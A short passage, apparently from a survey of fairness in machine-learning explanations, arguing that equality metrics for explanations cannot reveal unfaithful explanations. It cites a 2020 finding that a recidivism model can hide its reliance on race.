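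Measures of equality cannot distinguish these two cases. An explanation that never changes has a stability gap of zero, and the quality gaps of Zhao and colleagues are zero when both groups' explanations are equally poor. According to the survey, Dimanov and colleagues showed in 2020 that a recidivism model can appear to give race little importance while still relying on it. To detect this, researchers would have to measure faithfulness in each group before and after making the explanations more equal, which neither the FairX paper nor *GESD* does.
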